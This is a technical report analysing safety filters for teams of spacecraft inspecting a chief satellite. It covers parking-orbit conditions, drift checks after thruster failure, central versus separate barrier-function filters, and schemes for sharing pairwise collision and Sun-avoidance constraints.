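Equation 38 of the 2023 paper wrongly gives this second condition a minus sign. The sign is correct in equation 41, which defines the backup controller's target, and in the 2021 docking paper by Dunlap and colleagues. The wrong sign still gives a closed ellipse of the same size, but centred at $2y_0$ instead of on the chief. A deputy that starts 87 m farther from Earth than the chief and 100 m ahead of it would then drift through the chief's centre after 17 minutes.

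Even the correct conditions do not ensure a safe distance from the chief. The ellipse's radial amplitude, its greatest extent in x, is

$$b=\sqrt{x_0^2+y_0^2/4}$$

For an orbit in the x-y plane, b is the closest distance to the chief's centre. A deputy that parks 18 m directly ahead therefore comes within 9 m, less than the required 10 m. The conditions also place no limit on motion in z. A deputy at rest at x = y = 0 and z = 50 m satisfies them but then drifts into the chief. The filter should check that b is at least 10 m before it parks the deputy. Dunlap and colleagues write that a parked deputy can at least keep a safe separation from the chief, but this is certain only if b meets that limit.

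A parked deputy may break some of the other constraints. In the x-y plane, it always obeys the distance-dependent speed limit, but it exceeds the 1 m/s velocity cap if b is above about 487 m and leaves the 1 km region if b is above 500 m.

Where a deputy parks determines whether it enters the Sun keep-out cone. A deputy holding still ahead of the chief passes through the cone once per orbit. On a parking orbit in the x-y plane, the deputy circles the chief in the same direction as the Sun and at the same average rate, staying within 19.5° of a steady rotation. If it starts directly ahead of the chief while the Sun is directly behind, it stays inside the 30° cone permanently. If the Sun is also directly ahead at the start, the deputy never enters the cone and can keep photographing the sunlit side without using fuel.

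### Drift after a thruster failure

The fuel filter works only if the thrusters can still take the deputy to its parking orbit. The passive-safety constraints cover a sudden failure. Dunlap and colleagues predict each deputy's path without thrust, p(t), and require

$$\min_{0\le t\le 500\text{ s}}\|p_i(t)\|\ge 10\text{ m}$$

$$\min_{0\le t\le 500\text{ s}}\|p_i(t)-p_j(t)\|\ge 10\text{ m}$$

The first line protects the chief, and the second protects each pair of deputies. The barrier filter enforces both by changing any command that would make the drift unsafe. This usually takes little thrust, because one second of full thrust on one axis shifts the deputy's position by about 40 m after 500 seconds.

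The six-degree-of-freedom study gives some evidence that such a constraint works for the chief. Dunlap and colleagues found that policies trained and flown without the filter spent 0.99% of their time in states where losing thrust would lead to a collision within 500 seconds, compared with 0.0% with the filter.

The filter's 500-second prediction covers only 8% of an orbit. While the thrusters work, the filter keeps repeating the prediction and can respond when a collision comes within range. After they fail, only the first 500 seconds are known to be safe. The deputy at rest 50 m out of the orbital plane passes the check, yet it reaches contact distance after 22 minutes. Safety for all time requires an infinite horizon, as the 2023 paper notes. Its argument that the constraints are control invariant also assumes an infinite horizon, so it does not apply to the 500 seconds used in the simulations.

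Later designs check different periods of drift:

| Design | Must avoid | Length of drift | Use of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection filter, 2023 | chief and other deputies | 500 s | filter constraint |
| One learned deputy, 2024 | chief | 500 s | filter constraint with slack |
| One learned deputy, 2024 | chief | two days after the inspection | reward |
| Several learned deputies, 2024 | chief | 500 s | filter constraint with slack |
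| Several learned deputies, 2024 | chief | one orbit after the inspection | reward and condition for success |
| Rendezvous planner, 2025 | 25 m sphere around the target | one orbit | planning constraint |

In the multi-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues dropped the drift constraint between deputies, so their filter can allow two deputies onto a course where they would collide if their thrusters failed. The rendezvous planner in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) also checks the drift after burns that stop partway. The shield for impulsive burns uses an infinite horizon in a task with a 10 m/s fuel budget.

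Researchers differ on how much to rely on passive safety. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) prioritizes active safety, which requires that, even with some thrusters stuck off, the spacecraft always has an escape manoeuvre to a state where it can remain indefinitely. This permits more routes than passive safety, which can improve performance during normal operation. *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems* (2022) argues that escape manoeuvres are not enough, because some faults leave a spacecraft without any control for a time. It favours planning trajectories that keep the spacecraft apart even then. The 2023 inspection design uses both ideas, with an active manoeuvre for low fuel and a drift check for failed thrusters.

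### Several deputies parked at once

The 2023 fuel test used only one deputy, so it did not show whether several can park safely together. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear, so the difference between two parking orbits also satisfies the parking conditions. Each deputy therefore moves around the other on an ellipse with radial amplitude

$$b_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2/4}$$

If both orbits lie in the x-y plane, this is the closest the pair will come.

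In this report's own example, two deputies share an ellipse around the chief with a radial amplitude of 50 m. If their phases differ by θ, their closest distance is

$$d_{min}=100\text{ m}\times\sin(\theta/2)$$

A 10 m separation requires a phase difference of about 11.5°, so one deputy follows the other by about 195 seconds. The deputies are closest twice per orbit, once ahead of the chief and once behind it.

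Each backup controller steers its deputy to the nearest parking orbit without accounting for the other deputies, so two can park close together even though this ellipse has room for 31 at equal spacing. Suppose two deputies park 18 m apart along the y axis. They are safe at first, and a 500-second drift check predicts that they will still be 16 m apart when it ends. A quarter of an orbit after parking, however, they are only 9 m apart. They will collide unless the barrier filter is still running, in which case it will eventually use fuel to separate them, possibly exceeding the cap.

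A designer could prevent this by requiring $b_{ij}$ to be at least 10 m for every pair before the deputies park, and by reserving enough fuel to change their phases. The designer would also have to use the factor 2 instead of 4 in the separation constraint whenever an active deputy passes a parked one that has no fuel left to brake.

### A fuel cap and a fuel penalty

The learned-policy studies penalize fuel use in the reward but do not cap the total. At the full penalty set by van Wijk and colleagues, using 1 m/s subtracts as much reward as inspecting one new point adds. Using 0.9 m/s to inspect one more point therefore increases the reward, even if the policy has already used 19.5 m/s. The policy also has no input for the fuel already used, so it cannot adjust its fuel use based on how close the total is to 20 m/s. The policies in the two 2024 studies lack this input too.

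The penalty for using fuel is hard to set. When van Wijk and colleagues made it too low, the policy practically ignored fuel use. They settled on a schedule that raised the penalty slightly when average coverage exceeded 90% and lowered it when coverage fell below 80%. In the six-degree-of-freedom study, Dunlap and colleagues found that untrained deputies could learn to fly out of bounds to avoid the fuel penalty. A small reward for each time step during the first 3,000 seconds helped correct this.

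The resulting policies may use a moderate amount of fuel in typical runs, and learned teams can use much less per deputy. But an average below the 20 m/s limit, such as the interquartile means of van Wijk and colleagues, does not show that every run stays below it. A switching filter can enforce the limit in each run if its fuel prediction is accurate and includes a margin for delays. The filter may have to park a deputy before the inspection is complete, so a penalty is still useful for training policies that rarely reach the limit.

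## Simulated stress tests of one central filter and of separate filters

A team of deputies can share one safety filter, or each deputy can have its own. Dunlap and colleagues simulated both arrangements with five deputies in their 2023 paper. The shared filter succeeded in all 2,000 runs. The separate filters failed in about one run in eleven, always because of the same constraint. Worked figures below are calculated from that paper's published values unless another study is credited.

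### What each filter receives and decides

A centralized (or central) filter receives every deputy's state and requested command, and solves one quadratic program for the whole team. For five deputies, it chooses 15 thrust values together. With decentralized (or separate) filters, each deputy solves its own quadratic program for its own three thrust values. Each filter receives the positions and velocities of all the deputies, but not the other deputies' commands.

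For a constraint between one deputy and the chief, the missing commands make no difference. A pairwise constraint, however, depends on the thrust of both deputies. For deputies i and j, each of mass m, the barrier condition has the form

$$\dot h_0+\frac{e_{ij}\cdot(u_i-u_j)}{m}+\alpha(h)\ge 0$$

Here $\dot h_0$ is the rate at which the margin h would change without thrust, and $e_{ij}$ is the direction in which deputy i must move relative to deputy j to gain margin. A central filter chooses both $u_i$ and $u_j$. A separate filter chooses only $u_i$, so its designer must decide what to substitute for $u_j$. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that one agent's information is not enough to solve a shared condition like this one.

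The 2023 paper does not state what its separate filters use for the other deputy's thrust. Suppose a pair needs a thrust difference of 0.6 N along $e_{ij}$, and both filters follow the same rule:

| Rule for the other deputy | Thrust demanded of each deputy | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| It coasts | 0.6 N | 1.2 N, twice what the pair needs |
| It supplies half | 0.3 N | 0.6 N, exactly enough |
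| It pushes the wrong way at 1 N | 1.6 N | impossible with 1 N thrusters |

Other designs use versions of the last two rules. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes an earlier filter that splits responsibility evenly, but its own filter gives more to whichever vehicle is approaching the other. *Adaptation for Validation of a Consolidated Control Barrier Function based Control Synthesis* (2022) includes an allowance for the worst command from agents that do not communicate. It multiplies this allowance by $e^{-rH}$, where H is the overall safety margin and r is a positive constant. The allowance is therefore small when the agents are far from danger and applies in full at the edge of the safe set.

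Perhaps the most likely reading of the 2023 filters is that each deputy in a pair supplies half of the thrust difference needed to keep them apart. At the edge of the separation constraint, with its factor of 4, that difference is about 1.9 N. A filter that assumed the other deputy was coasting would have to get all of it from its own deputy's 1 N thrusters.

### Five deputies under a hostile controller

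In a 3,000-second demonstration, Dunlap and colleagues used a controller designed to drive the five deputies together and then out of bounds. The safety filter kept the deputies within the constraints.

The run was long enough to make this a fairly broad test. A deputy at the speed limit needs at least 19 minutes to fly from the chief to the 1 km boundary, so there was time for both kinds of attack. The Sun also turned through about 177° in Hill's frame. If two deputies had held still relative to each other in the x-y plane, the line between them would have come too close to the Sun's direction at some point in almost every case.

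Still, this is one scripted scenario. A failure that needs an unusual arrangement of three or four deputies could easily be absent from it.

### 2,000 starts without requested thrust

In the second experiment, a Monte Carlo test, Dunlap and colleagues simulated five deputies for 500 seconds from each of 2,000 sampled starting states. The requested thrust was always zero, so the filters had to act only when drifting would have broken a constraint.

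The central filter succeeded in 100% of the runs, while the separate filters succeeded in 90.95% and failed in 181 runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. The 95% confidence interval for the separate filters' failure rate is about 8% to 10%.

Whether a quadratic program has a solution depends on the deputies' states and thrust limits. The request affects only which solution the program selects. Requesting zero thrust is therefore a harder test than it may look, because a reckless request could not have made any single program infeasible. Over time, though, requests determine where the deputies go, so a learned policy that repeatedly brought several deputies to the edge of several constraints could create states that the sampling rarely produced. The test did not include such a policy, navigation error, delay or other team sizes.

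The central filter had no failures in 2,000 runs, so its true failure rate is below about 0.15%, or one in 670, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to 500-second runs from the same distribution of starting states. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The 9% risk measured for separate filters also covers only one 500-second run, while a complete inspection takes at least 3,060 seconds, or about six such runs. If each 500-second stretch independently carried that risk, about 44% of inspections would include a failure. For the central filter, the same calculation raises the upper bound from 0.15% to 0.9%. Independence is a crude assumption, because states in the middle of an inspection do not resemble random starts, so the true figures could be lower or higher.

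The central filter's perfect score also does not prove that its program always has a solution. With the three converging deputies described earlier, the program would have no solution even if the central filter enforced only the braking constraints.

### How a deputy runs out of acceptable commands

All the failures of the separate filters came from the pairwise Sun constraint, which keeps the line between two deputies at least 30° from the Sun's direction. The failures occurred when a deputy had conflicting requirements and could not deliver the thrust that the other deputies relied on.

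An invented example shows how this can happen. Three deputies, B, A and C, are in a straight line with A in the middle. The Sun's direction is turning towards the line and has almost reached the 30° limit, so the line has to turn away. In this example, each neighbouring pair needs a thrust difference of 0.6 N perpendicular to the line, and the separate filters split this difference evenly.

1. The filter on B orders 0.3 N in one direction and leaves the other 0.3 N to A.
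2. The filter on C orders 0.3 N in the opposite direction and also leaves 0.3 N to A.
3. The filter on A needs 0.3 N one way for the pair with B and 0.3 N the other way for the pair with C. No command does both, so its program is infeasible.
4. B and C do not receive A's command, so they do not make up the difference. Even if A simply coasts, each pair gets half the thrust it needs, and the Sun's direction crosses the limit.

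A central filter would turn the line about its middle by leaving A alone and having B and C thrust at 0.6 N in opposite directions, well within their limits. The team has enough thrust in both arrangements, but the separate filters require some of it from the one deputy that cannot supply it.

Under the coasting rule, B and C would each deliver the full 0.6 N and the line would turn in time, although A's program would still be infeasible. A's behavior would then depend on how its software handles infeasibility. The paper doesn't state which rule it used, so someone repeating the test could use a different one and get a different failure rate.

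A more general result supports this account. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a team of robots with separate filters can lose safety only after at least one robot's program becomes infeasible because its constraints conflict. If this also holds for spacecraft filters, engineers could use an infeasible program as an early warning of a safety violation.

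The pairwise Sun constraint caused the trouble, which is unsurprising because each line between two deputies has to avoid 13% of all directions, and five deputies have ten such lines. If the directions were random and independent, only about a quarter of teams would have all ten lines clear of the Sun. The forbidden directions also move with the Sun, which turns through 29° in 500 seconds, enough to sweep over about 9% of the lines that were clear at the start. Roughly six in ten teams that started clear would therefore have had to move at least one deputy from its starting position to stay clear. The separation constraint is much less demanding, since it does not restrict two deputies tens of metres apart unless they are closing fast.

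None of the 181 failures came from breaching a separation constraint, so the immediate danger was to a sensor, not a spacecraft. The sensor would be in danger only if a deputy pointed its sensor at its neighbour at the wrong moment. A success rate also counts a breach of a tenth of a degree the same as one of twenty degrees.

### Remedies and their costs

Dunlap and colleagues reran the test without the pairwise Sun constraint, and the separate filters then succeeded in 100% of runs. Dropping the constraint removes almost no protection if every sensor stays on the chief, because the other Sun constraint still covers that line of sight. But if deputies also inspect each other, their sensors lose this protection during those inspections. A compromise could be to enforce the constraint only for a pair about to turn to inspect each other.

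A deputy can also protect its sensor by turning instead of moving. In the 2024 multi-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues required each sensor to point at least 20° away from the Sun, and their list of constraints has no Sun constraint between deputies. Reaction wheels can meet this requirement by rotating the spacecraft, which leaves the thrusters free for avoiding collisions. However, a deputy loses inspection time if it has to look away while the Sun passes behind the chief.

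Slack variables, as in the 2024 study, are another option. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) ranks its slack variables by urgency and acknowledges that this weakens the guarantee for the less critical constraints. That seems reasonable for inspection, because a few seconds of glare are better than a collision. But slack does not supply the missing thrust, so in the example with B, A and C, the filter on A would find a solution and the line would still cross the limit.

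Lowering $a_{max}$ in the Sun constraint holds thrust in reserve and requires little extra distance. For two deputies holding still 200 m apart, the edge of the cone advances at about 0.2 m/s. Matching that speed takes 0.27 m at the full $a_{max}$ and 0.54 m at half of it. A reserve helps only if the deputy has too little thrust for duties that point in compatible directions, so it cannot help A, whose two duties are opposite.

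Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, distinguish these cases by comparing the thrust or other effort that the constraints require with what the actuators can supply. The comparison shows whether stronger actuators or a different barrier gain (how quickly the filter lets the margin shrink) could resolve a conflict, and it identifies the interaction responsible. In 52 infeasible cases from their simulations, relaxing an interaction identified this way restored a solution 94% of the time. For inspectors, this suggests relaxing one Sun constraint for one pair at one moment, which gives up far less than deleting all ten.

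The central filter enforces every constraint at full strength, and it did not need to relax any in the 2023 test. However, every state and requested command has to reach one computer, and the approved thrust has to get back to each deputy before the next control step. If the link fails, a deputy needs another way to stay safe, and a separate filter is an obvious candidate. A team might therefore need working separate filters even if it normally relies on a central one. Other designs keep the filters separate but assign responsibility for each shared constraint in advance, for example through the auction in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025).

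### Later tests under other conditions

Later spacecraft studies vary some conditions that the 2023 test held fixed, but none compares a central filter with separate ones.

| Study | Team | Source of the commands | Main difference from the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues, 2024 | 1 to 5 deputies | learned policies | team size and looser speed limits |
| Parikh and colleagues, 2025 | 2 modules | path-following controller | estimated positions |
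| Stephenson and Schaub, 2025 | 2 deputies | learned policy | short burns, with drag and Earth's oblateness |

The 2024 study relies more on the separation constraint. Its speed limit rises with distance at 7.5n, compared with 2n in 2023, so a deputy 100 m from the chief may fly at 0.97 m/s instead of 0.41 m/s. Two deputies meeting head-on there could close at 1.94 m/s, too fast to stop within a 10 m gap even if both brake fully. The 2023 speed limit alone would have prevented that encounter. The perfect success rates with three or more deputies are encouraging, because a collision would have counted as a failure. But the rates are interquartile means, and the study does not report constraint violations separately, so its results cannot show how often the filter used its slack.

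Parikh and colleagues ran the test that includes navigation error. Their central program works with estimated positions, and they enlarge each module's safety radius in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. They state that this approach no longer carries the barrier function's guarantee, and they claim only that it leads to fewer collisions than leaving the radius unchanged. Twelve of the 500 runs broke a constraint. In one of them, the modules' centres came within about 11 cm of each other, when the constraint required 17 cm. The modules are 10 cm cubes, so whether they touched depends on their orientation.

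This violation rate can't be compared directly with the central filter's rate of zero in 2023, because the barrier filter had control only when the two modules were about to collide, and a different method kept them away from the satellite the rest of the time. Still, the violation rate is a reason not to assume that the 2023 result holds for a team that has to estimate its members' positions.

None of these tests includes a communication delay, which could matter at close range. For two deputies meeting head-on 100 m from the chief at the 2023 speed limit, a one-second delay would add 0.8 m to the 2.1 m they need to stop.

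Stephenson and Schaub, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, avoid the coordination problem through timing. Their deputies fire short burns and then drift, and only one chooses a new burn at a time. The shield can therefore predict the others' paths without having to estimate their thrust. It can also always cancel the new burn, because the deputy is already on a passively safe path. In 1,000 simulated cases with two deputies, the shield prevented every collision between them, whereas the same policy without it led to collisions in 15% of cases. The shield's predictions left out drag and Earth's oblateness, although the simulation included both. A deputy that thrusts continuously has no such safe default, because coasting may violate the next constraint.

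## How shared constraints are divided and how they grow with the number of deputies

Deputies that thrust continuously have to satisfy their pairwise constraints while several of them manoeuvre at once. In a larger team, each filter needs more computing time because it has more constraints to process, and there are more situations in which no command satisfies them all. A faster processor helps only with the computing time. Unless credited to a study, the counts and worked figures below are original calculations from published values.

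### Constraint counts

Without the fuel cap, the 2023 list of Dunlap and colleagues puts eight constraints per deputy into the quadratic program, counting the velocity caps as three. Each pair of deputies adds three more, for separation, the Sun and passive safety. For N deputies, a central filter therefore has

$$8N+\frac{3N(N-1)}{2}$$

constraints on 3N thrust values. Each separate filter has 8 + 3(N − 1) constraints on three thrust values.

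| Deputies | Pairs | Central filter: thrust values | Central filter: constraints | Each separate filter: thrust values | Each separate filter: constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 70 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 215 | 3 | 35 |
| 20 | 190 | 60 | 730 | 3 | 65 |

These counts exclude the upper and lower limits on each thrust value. With seven or more deputies, most of the central filter's constraints are pairwise.

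Interior-point methods, a common type of solver, do work per iteration roughly proportional to the number of constraints times the square of the number of variables. Going from five deputies to ten multiplies that work by about 12 for the central filter and by less than 2 for each separate filter. Dunlap and colleagues give no solution times, but a program with 30 variables is small for numerical optimization, and a solver can save work because each pairwise constraint involves only six of them. Computing time is therefore unlikely to limit a team of ten. The learned policies avoid this growth because their observations have a fixed size.

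The number of constraints is a poor guide to the chance of a conflict, because some constraints rule out nothing the deputies can do. With α(h) = 0.1h, as in the earlier examples, the separation constraint for two deputies at rest 200 m apart only forbids them to accelerate towards each other at more than 0.77 m/s². At full thrust on every axis they can reach at most 0.29 m/s², so removing the constraint would save time without changing any command.

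A conflict needs at least two demanding constraints on the same deputy. There are 30 ways to choose one deputy and two of its neighbours in a team of five, and 360 in a team of ten. If each combination carried the same small risk, doubling the team would make a conflict about 12 times as likely. In practice, spacing probably matters more, and ten widely spread deputies may well be safer than five close together. Wider spacing does not help much with the pairwise Sun constraint, which depends on the direction of the line between two deputies and can be demanding at any distance.

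### Splitting one condition into two

The barrier condition for a pair, given earlier, can be rearranged to show how much thrust the pair needs:

$$e_{ij}\cdot u_i-e_{ij}\cdot u_j\ge b_{ij},\qquad b_{ij}=-m\big(\dot h_0+\alpha(h)\big)$$

As before, $e_{ij}$ is the direction in which deputy i must move relative to deputy j to increase the margin. When $b_{ij}$ is positive, the pair must produce at least that much thrust difference in this direction. When it is negative, the pair meets the constraint even with no thrust difference.

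Two separate filters can share this condition if deputy i takes a fraction w of it, between 0 and 1, and deputy j takes the rest:

$$e_{ij}\cdot u_i\ge w\,b_{ij}$$

$$-e_{ij}\cdot u_j\ge (1-w)\,b_{ij}$$

Adding the two local conditions proves that this is safe. The left sides sum to $e_{ij}\cdot(u_i-u_j)$ and the right sides to $b_{ij}$, so two commands that satisfy the local conditions also satisfy the shared one. Each filter can therefore enforce its own condition without receiving the other's command.

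A pair can be safe even when one deputy does not supply its share. If the pair needs 0.6 N, deputy i could supply all of it while deputy j coasts. An even split forbids this because deputy j has not supplied its 0.3 N. Separate filters therefore reject some safe commands that a central filter could allow.

The two deputies also have to agree on w. If each assumes a share of 0.4, together they supply only 0.48 N of the required 0.6 N. A share of 0.6 each is more cautious when the pair has to separate. But if $b_{ij}$ is −0.6 N, it lets each deputy push towards the other with 0.36 N, for a total of 0.72 N, exceeding the acceptable 0.6 N. The two shares must therefore add up to exactly one, unless the designer uses different shares for positive and negative $b_{ij}$.

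Deputy j is still constrained when its share is zero. With w = 1, the second condition becomes $-e_{ij}\cdot u_j\ge 0$, so deputy j may coast or thrust away from deputy i but may not thrust towards it.

Thrust limits can make a local condition infeasible even for a single pair. Two deputies at the edge of their separation constraint need a thrust difference of 1.87 N. An even split requires 0.94 N from each, just within the 1 N limit. A 60–40 split would require 1.12 N from one of them, which it cannot deliver along a thruster axis, although the pair has 2 N available. Dunlap and colleagues suggest adjusting α to reduce the failures of separate filters. This changes how early the deputies start to respond, but the pair still needs 1.87 N at the edge, because h and therefore α(h) are zero there.

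### Shares based on acceleration limits

Wang and colleagues set the shares in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration, so the more agile robot does more of the avoiding. Suppose a fault has reduced one deputy's thrust to 0.5 N while its neighbour still has 1 N, and the designer has built the separation constraint for those limits. At the constraint boundary, a head-on pair needs 1.5 N in total. An even split would require 0.75 N from each, which is more than the damaged deputy can produce. Proportional shares require 0.5 N from the damaged deputy and 1 N from its neighbour, exactly what each has available.

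They give three versions of the split. The first divides the total required acceleration, as above. The second divides the rate at which the safety margin may shrink, and makes each robot responsible for the part its own motion causes. The third, a hybrid, divides only the terms that contain the acceleration limits. Robots using the hybrid don't need to be told a neighbour's limit, because they can estimate it by watching the neighbour move.

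Wang and colleagues argue that all three preserve safety, because the local conditions add up to the shared one. This holds as long as every robot can satisfy its local conditions, which is easier in some versions than in others. Suppose one deputy is at rest and an identical one approaches it head-on, at the edge of the separation constraint. Each deputy must supply 0.94 N if the required acceleration is divided or the hybrid is used. If the permitted shrinkage is divided, the moving deputy must supply the full 1.87 N, because its motion is the whole reason the margin is shrinking. Its program is infeasible, even though the pair could stop in time.

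Dunlap and colleagues credit their braking formulas for separation, the keep-in distance and the Sun cones to earlier work by Hibbard, Topcu and Hobbs (2022) on filters for multi-agent space systems. In the 2023 study, each deputy moves independently of the others, so only the constraints link them. This makes it straightforward to split a shared constraint between two deputies in orbit. Natural motion changes $\dot h_0$, but both deputies can calculate it, and the addition proof stays the same.

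### One deputy giving way to two others

Adding a second neighbour creates a problem that no proof for a single pair covers. For example, suppose deputies A, B and C all have zero requested thrust, and pairs A–B and A–C each need a thrust difference of 0.6 N. The directions in which A can thrust to help each pair are 120° apart, and the direction halfway between them lies along one of A's thruster axes. There is no constraint between B and C.

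If A has to supply q newtons in both directions, it must thrust with q/cos 60°, or 2q, along the halfway direction. Whether the team can cope depends on how it divides the work:

| Division of the work | Thrust of A | Thrust of B | Thrust of C | Feasible with 1 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair splits evenly | 0.60 N | 0.30 N | 0.30 N | yes |
| A gives way to both | 1.20 N | 0 | 0 | no |
| A gives way to B, and C gives way to A | 0.69 N | 0 | 0.60 N | yes |
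| A central filter decides | 0.40 N | 0.40 N | 0.40 N | yes |

When A gives way to both, its full 1 N provides 0.5 N for each pair. B and C would each need to add only 0.1 N, but their filters do not require it. When A gives way only to B, it needs 0.69 N instead of 0.60 N, because it also has to avoid pushing towards C. The central filter minimises the sum of squared thrusts, which here assigns the same amount of thrust to all three.

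Whether A can give way to both neighbours depends as much on the angle between the two directions as on the size of the demands. With these numbers, A can do so without their help only if the directions are within about 106° of each other. If A splits each demand evenly with the neighbour, the limit is about 145°. If the directions are exactly opposite, as in the earlier example of three deputies in a line, A cannot help both pairs at once.

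The same calculation may help explain the 90.95% success rate of the separate filters in the 2023 test. Without natural motion or rotation of the cone, a pair at the edge of its Sun constraint would need about 0.94 N, or 0.47 N from each deputy under an even split. A deputy at the edge of two such constraints can satisfy both only if their directions are within about 124° of each other, assuming it has 1 N available in the direction halfway between them. If the directions were random, they would be farther apart than that in roughly one case in five.

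### Auctioning the responsibility

*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* assigns each shared constraint to one of the two deputies where possible, instead of splitting it between them. For every active constraint, each deputy calculates the smallest squared change to its own command that would satisfy the constraint and sends this number to its neighbours as a bid. If the change would exceed its acceleration limit, it bids infinity. The deputy with the lower bid takes responsibility, subject to a cap on how many constraints one deputy may take. If neither can satisfy the constraint alone, both enforce it.

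Assigning each pairwise constraint to only one deputy could shorten the separate filters' programs. Ten deputies have 135 pairwise constraints between them, so each deputy would enforce an average of 13.5 instead of 27.

But a vehicle calculates its bid for one constraint at a time. In the three-deputy example, suppose that B and C each request 0.2 N towards A. If each bid assumes that the other deputy in the pair coasts, A would have to change its command by 0.6 N for either pair, while B or C would have to change its command by 0.8 N. A therefore wins both auctions. It has enough thrust for either duty alone but not for both, which together need at least 1.2 N. Limiting each deputy to one duty would prevent this, but it could also stop A from taking two duties that are easy to combine.

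The vehicle that loses the auction can also weaken the protection the constraint provides. When two vehicles can communicate, the filter assumes that both will accelerate away equally hard, so the winner supplies only half the acceleration the pair needs. The loser no longer enforces the constraint and may supply none. If the filter instead assumes that the neighbour coasts, the winner supplies the full amount, but the loser can still accelerate towards it and cancel part of the effect. Having the winner supply the full amount and adding the condition $-e_{ij}\cdot u_j\ge 0$ for the loser would fix this. It would also bring the number of pairwise conditions per deputy back to 27.

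As a partial remedy, vehicles always enforce constraints with neighbours in a close "forced zone". The paper describes its simulations with 3, 8 and 20 vehicles as safe, but it gives no failure rates or minimum separations and no theorem for the auction itself. The simulated vehicles move in a plane without orbital dynamics. Relying on the auction in orbit would be hard to justify without a proof or a much larger test.

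### Ignoring distant neighbours and ranking the rest

*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* reduces the number of constraints with two triggers. A vehicle enforces separation from a neighbour only if the neighbour is within a critical range and the two would pass too close at their current velocities. With r as their relative position and v as their relative velocity, the closest approach comes after

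$$T=-\frac{r\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

This formula assumes straight-line motion. For two inspectors with a relative speed of 0.4 m/s, the 2n terms in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations shift the predicted position by about 1.5 m after a minute and about 100 m after 500 seconds. An inspection filter could instead use the exact drift equations, which are also simple to evaluate. The range trigger is a poor fit for the pairwise Sun constraint because it would switch that constraint off for distant pairs even when they are about to line up with the Sun.

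The paper proves that a single pair always has an acceptable command within its acceleration limits, and the proof counts the braking of both vehicles. If the radio link fails, the filter assumes that the neighbour coasts, so only half of that braking remains. A designer would then have to halve the braking strength in the barrier function, which the paper does not do. The separation constraint for inspectors needs the factor 2 instead of 4 for the same reason.

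With several neighbours, slack variables absorb any conflict. Each variable's penalty is larger when the neighbour is closer or the closest approach is sooner. The penalty is proportional to the slack instead of its square, which affects how any shortfall is divided between pairs. Suppose that A must give way to both B and C, that B is more urgent, and that the program includes A's 1 N limit. With a proportional penalty, the pair A–B gets its full 0.6 N and A–C is 0.2 N short. With a squared penalty and equal weights, each pair would be 0.1 N short.

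The paper's simulation barely tests this ranking. Two of the three vehicles collide after 6.43 seconds without the filter and stay apart with it. The third is far enough away to follow almost the same path in both cases, so no vehicle faces an urgent collision risk from two neighbours at once. The vehicles are again simple masses without orbital dynamics.

### Learning to avoid crowded encounters

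A policy can also learn to stay out of situations that its filter cannot resolve. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, combine such training with a filter for drones and simulated air taxis. They use the term "leaky corner" for a state in which each pair of vehicles could avoid a collision on its own but the whole group cannot. In their example, three air taxis pass every pairwise safety test at the start but still come too close, even though all three try to avoid each other.

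To find every leaky corner, engineers would have to analyse the group as a whole. The relative state of two inspectors has six numbers, so a grid with 20 values per number has 64 million points. With three inspectors, the state has 12 numbers and the grid has about 4 × 10¹⁵ points. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate safe sets only for pairs and use them to derive a simpler condition for larger groups.

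The condition distinguishes between a cooperative neighbour, which can avoid a collision if both vehicles help, and a more distant neighbour, which can keep clear whatever the other vehicle does. Choi and colleagues prove that a vehicle can avoid all its neighbours if at most one of them is too close to keep clear alone. The vehicle cooperates with that neighbour, and the others keep clear of the vehicle. However, the proof only covers collisions with that one vehicle, and its neighbours may still get in each other's way as they keep clear of it. Choi and colleagues state this limitation and rely on training to reduce such conflicts.

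The condition gives a conflict range of 1 m for drones that must stay 0.5 m apart and 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. During training, a policy loses reward when more than one neighbour is inside this range and approaching. A single close neighbour brings no penalty, so the policy does not learn to avoid every encounter. The filter is off for the first half of training, so the policy can start learning the task without restriction. The required separation then grows from zero to its final value.

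As a rough guide for inspectors 100 m from the chief, one deputy alone can stop the fastest permitted approach within 4.2 m. Adding the 10 m separation suggests a conflict range of about 14 m between centres. A penalty based on distance would again not address the Sun constraint, so a designer would need a second penalty for lines close to the Sun's direction.

The filter acts only on each vehicle's most urgent neighbour. Each vehicle in a pair solves the same program for both vehicles' commands and carries out its own part. In the three-deputy example, suppose A responds to B while both B and C respond to A. The pair A–B gets its full 0.6 N. C supplies 0.3 N for the pair A–C, but A's response to B offsets part of this, leaving the pair only 0.15 N. The filter therefore depends heavily on the policy to keep such encounters rare.

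### Giving each vehicle its own space

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) avoids shared separation constraints by giving each vehicle a ball of space in which it can always stop. At every step, a vehicle plans one path for its task and another that brings it to a stop without leaving its ball. Both paths start with the same command. If the balls do not overlap, every vehicle can follow its stopping path without considering the others.

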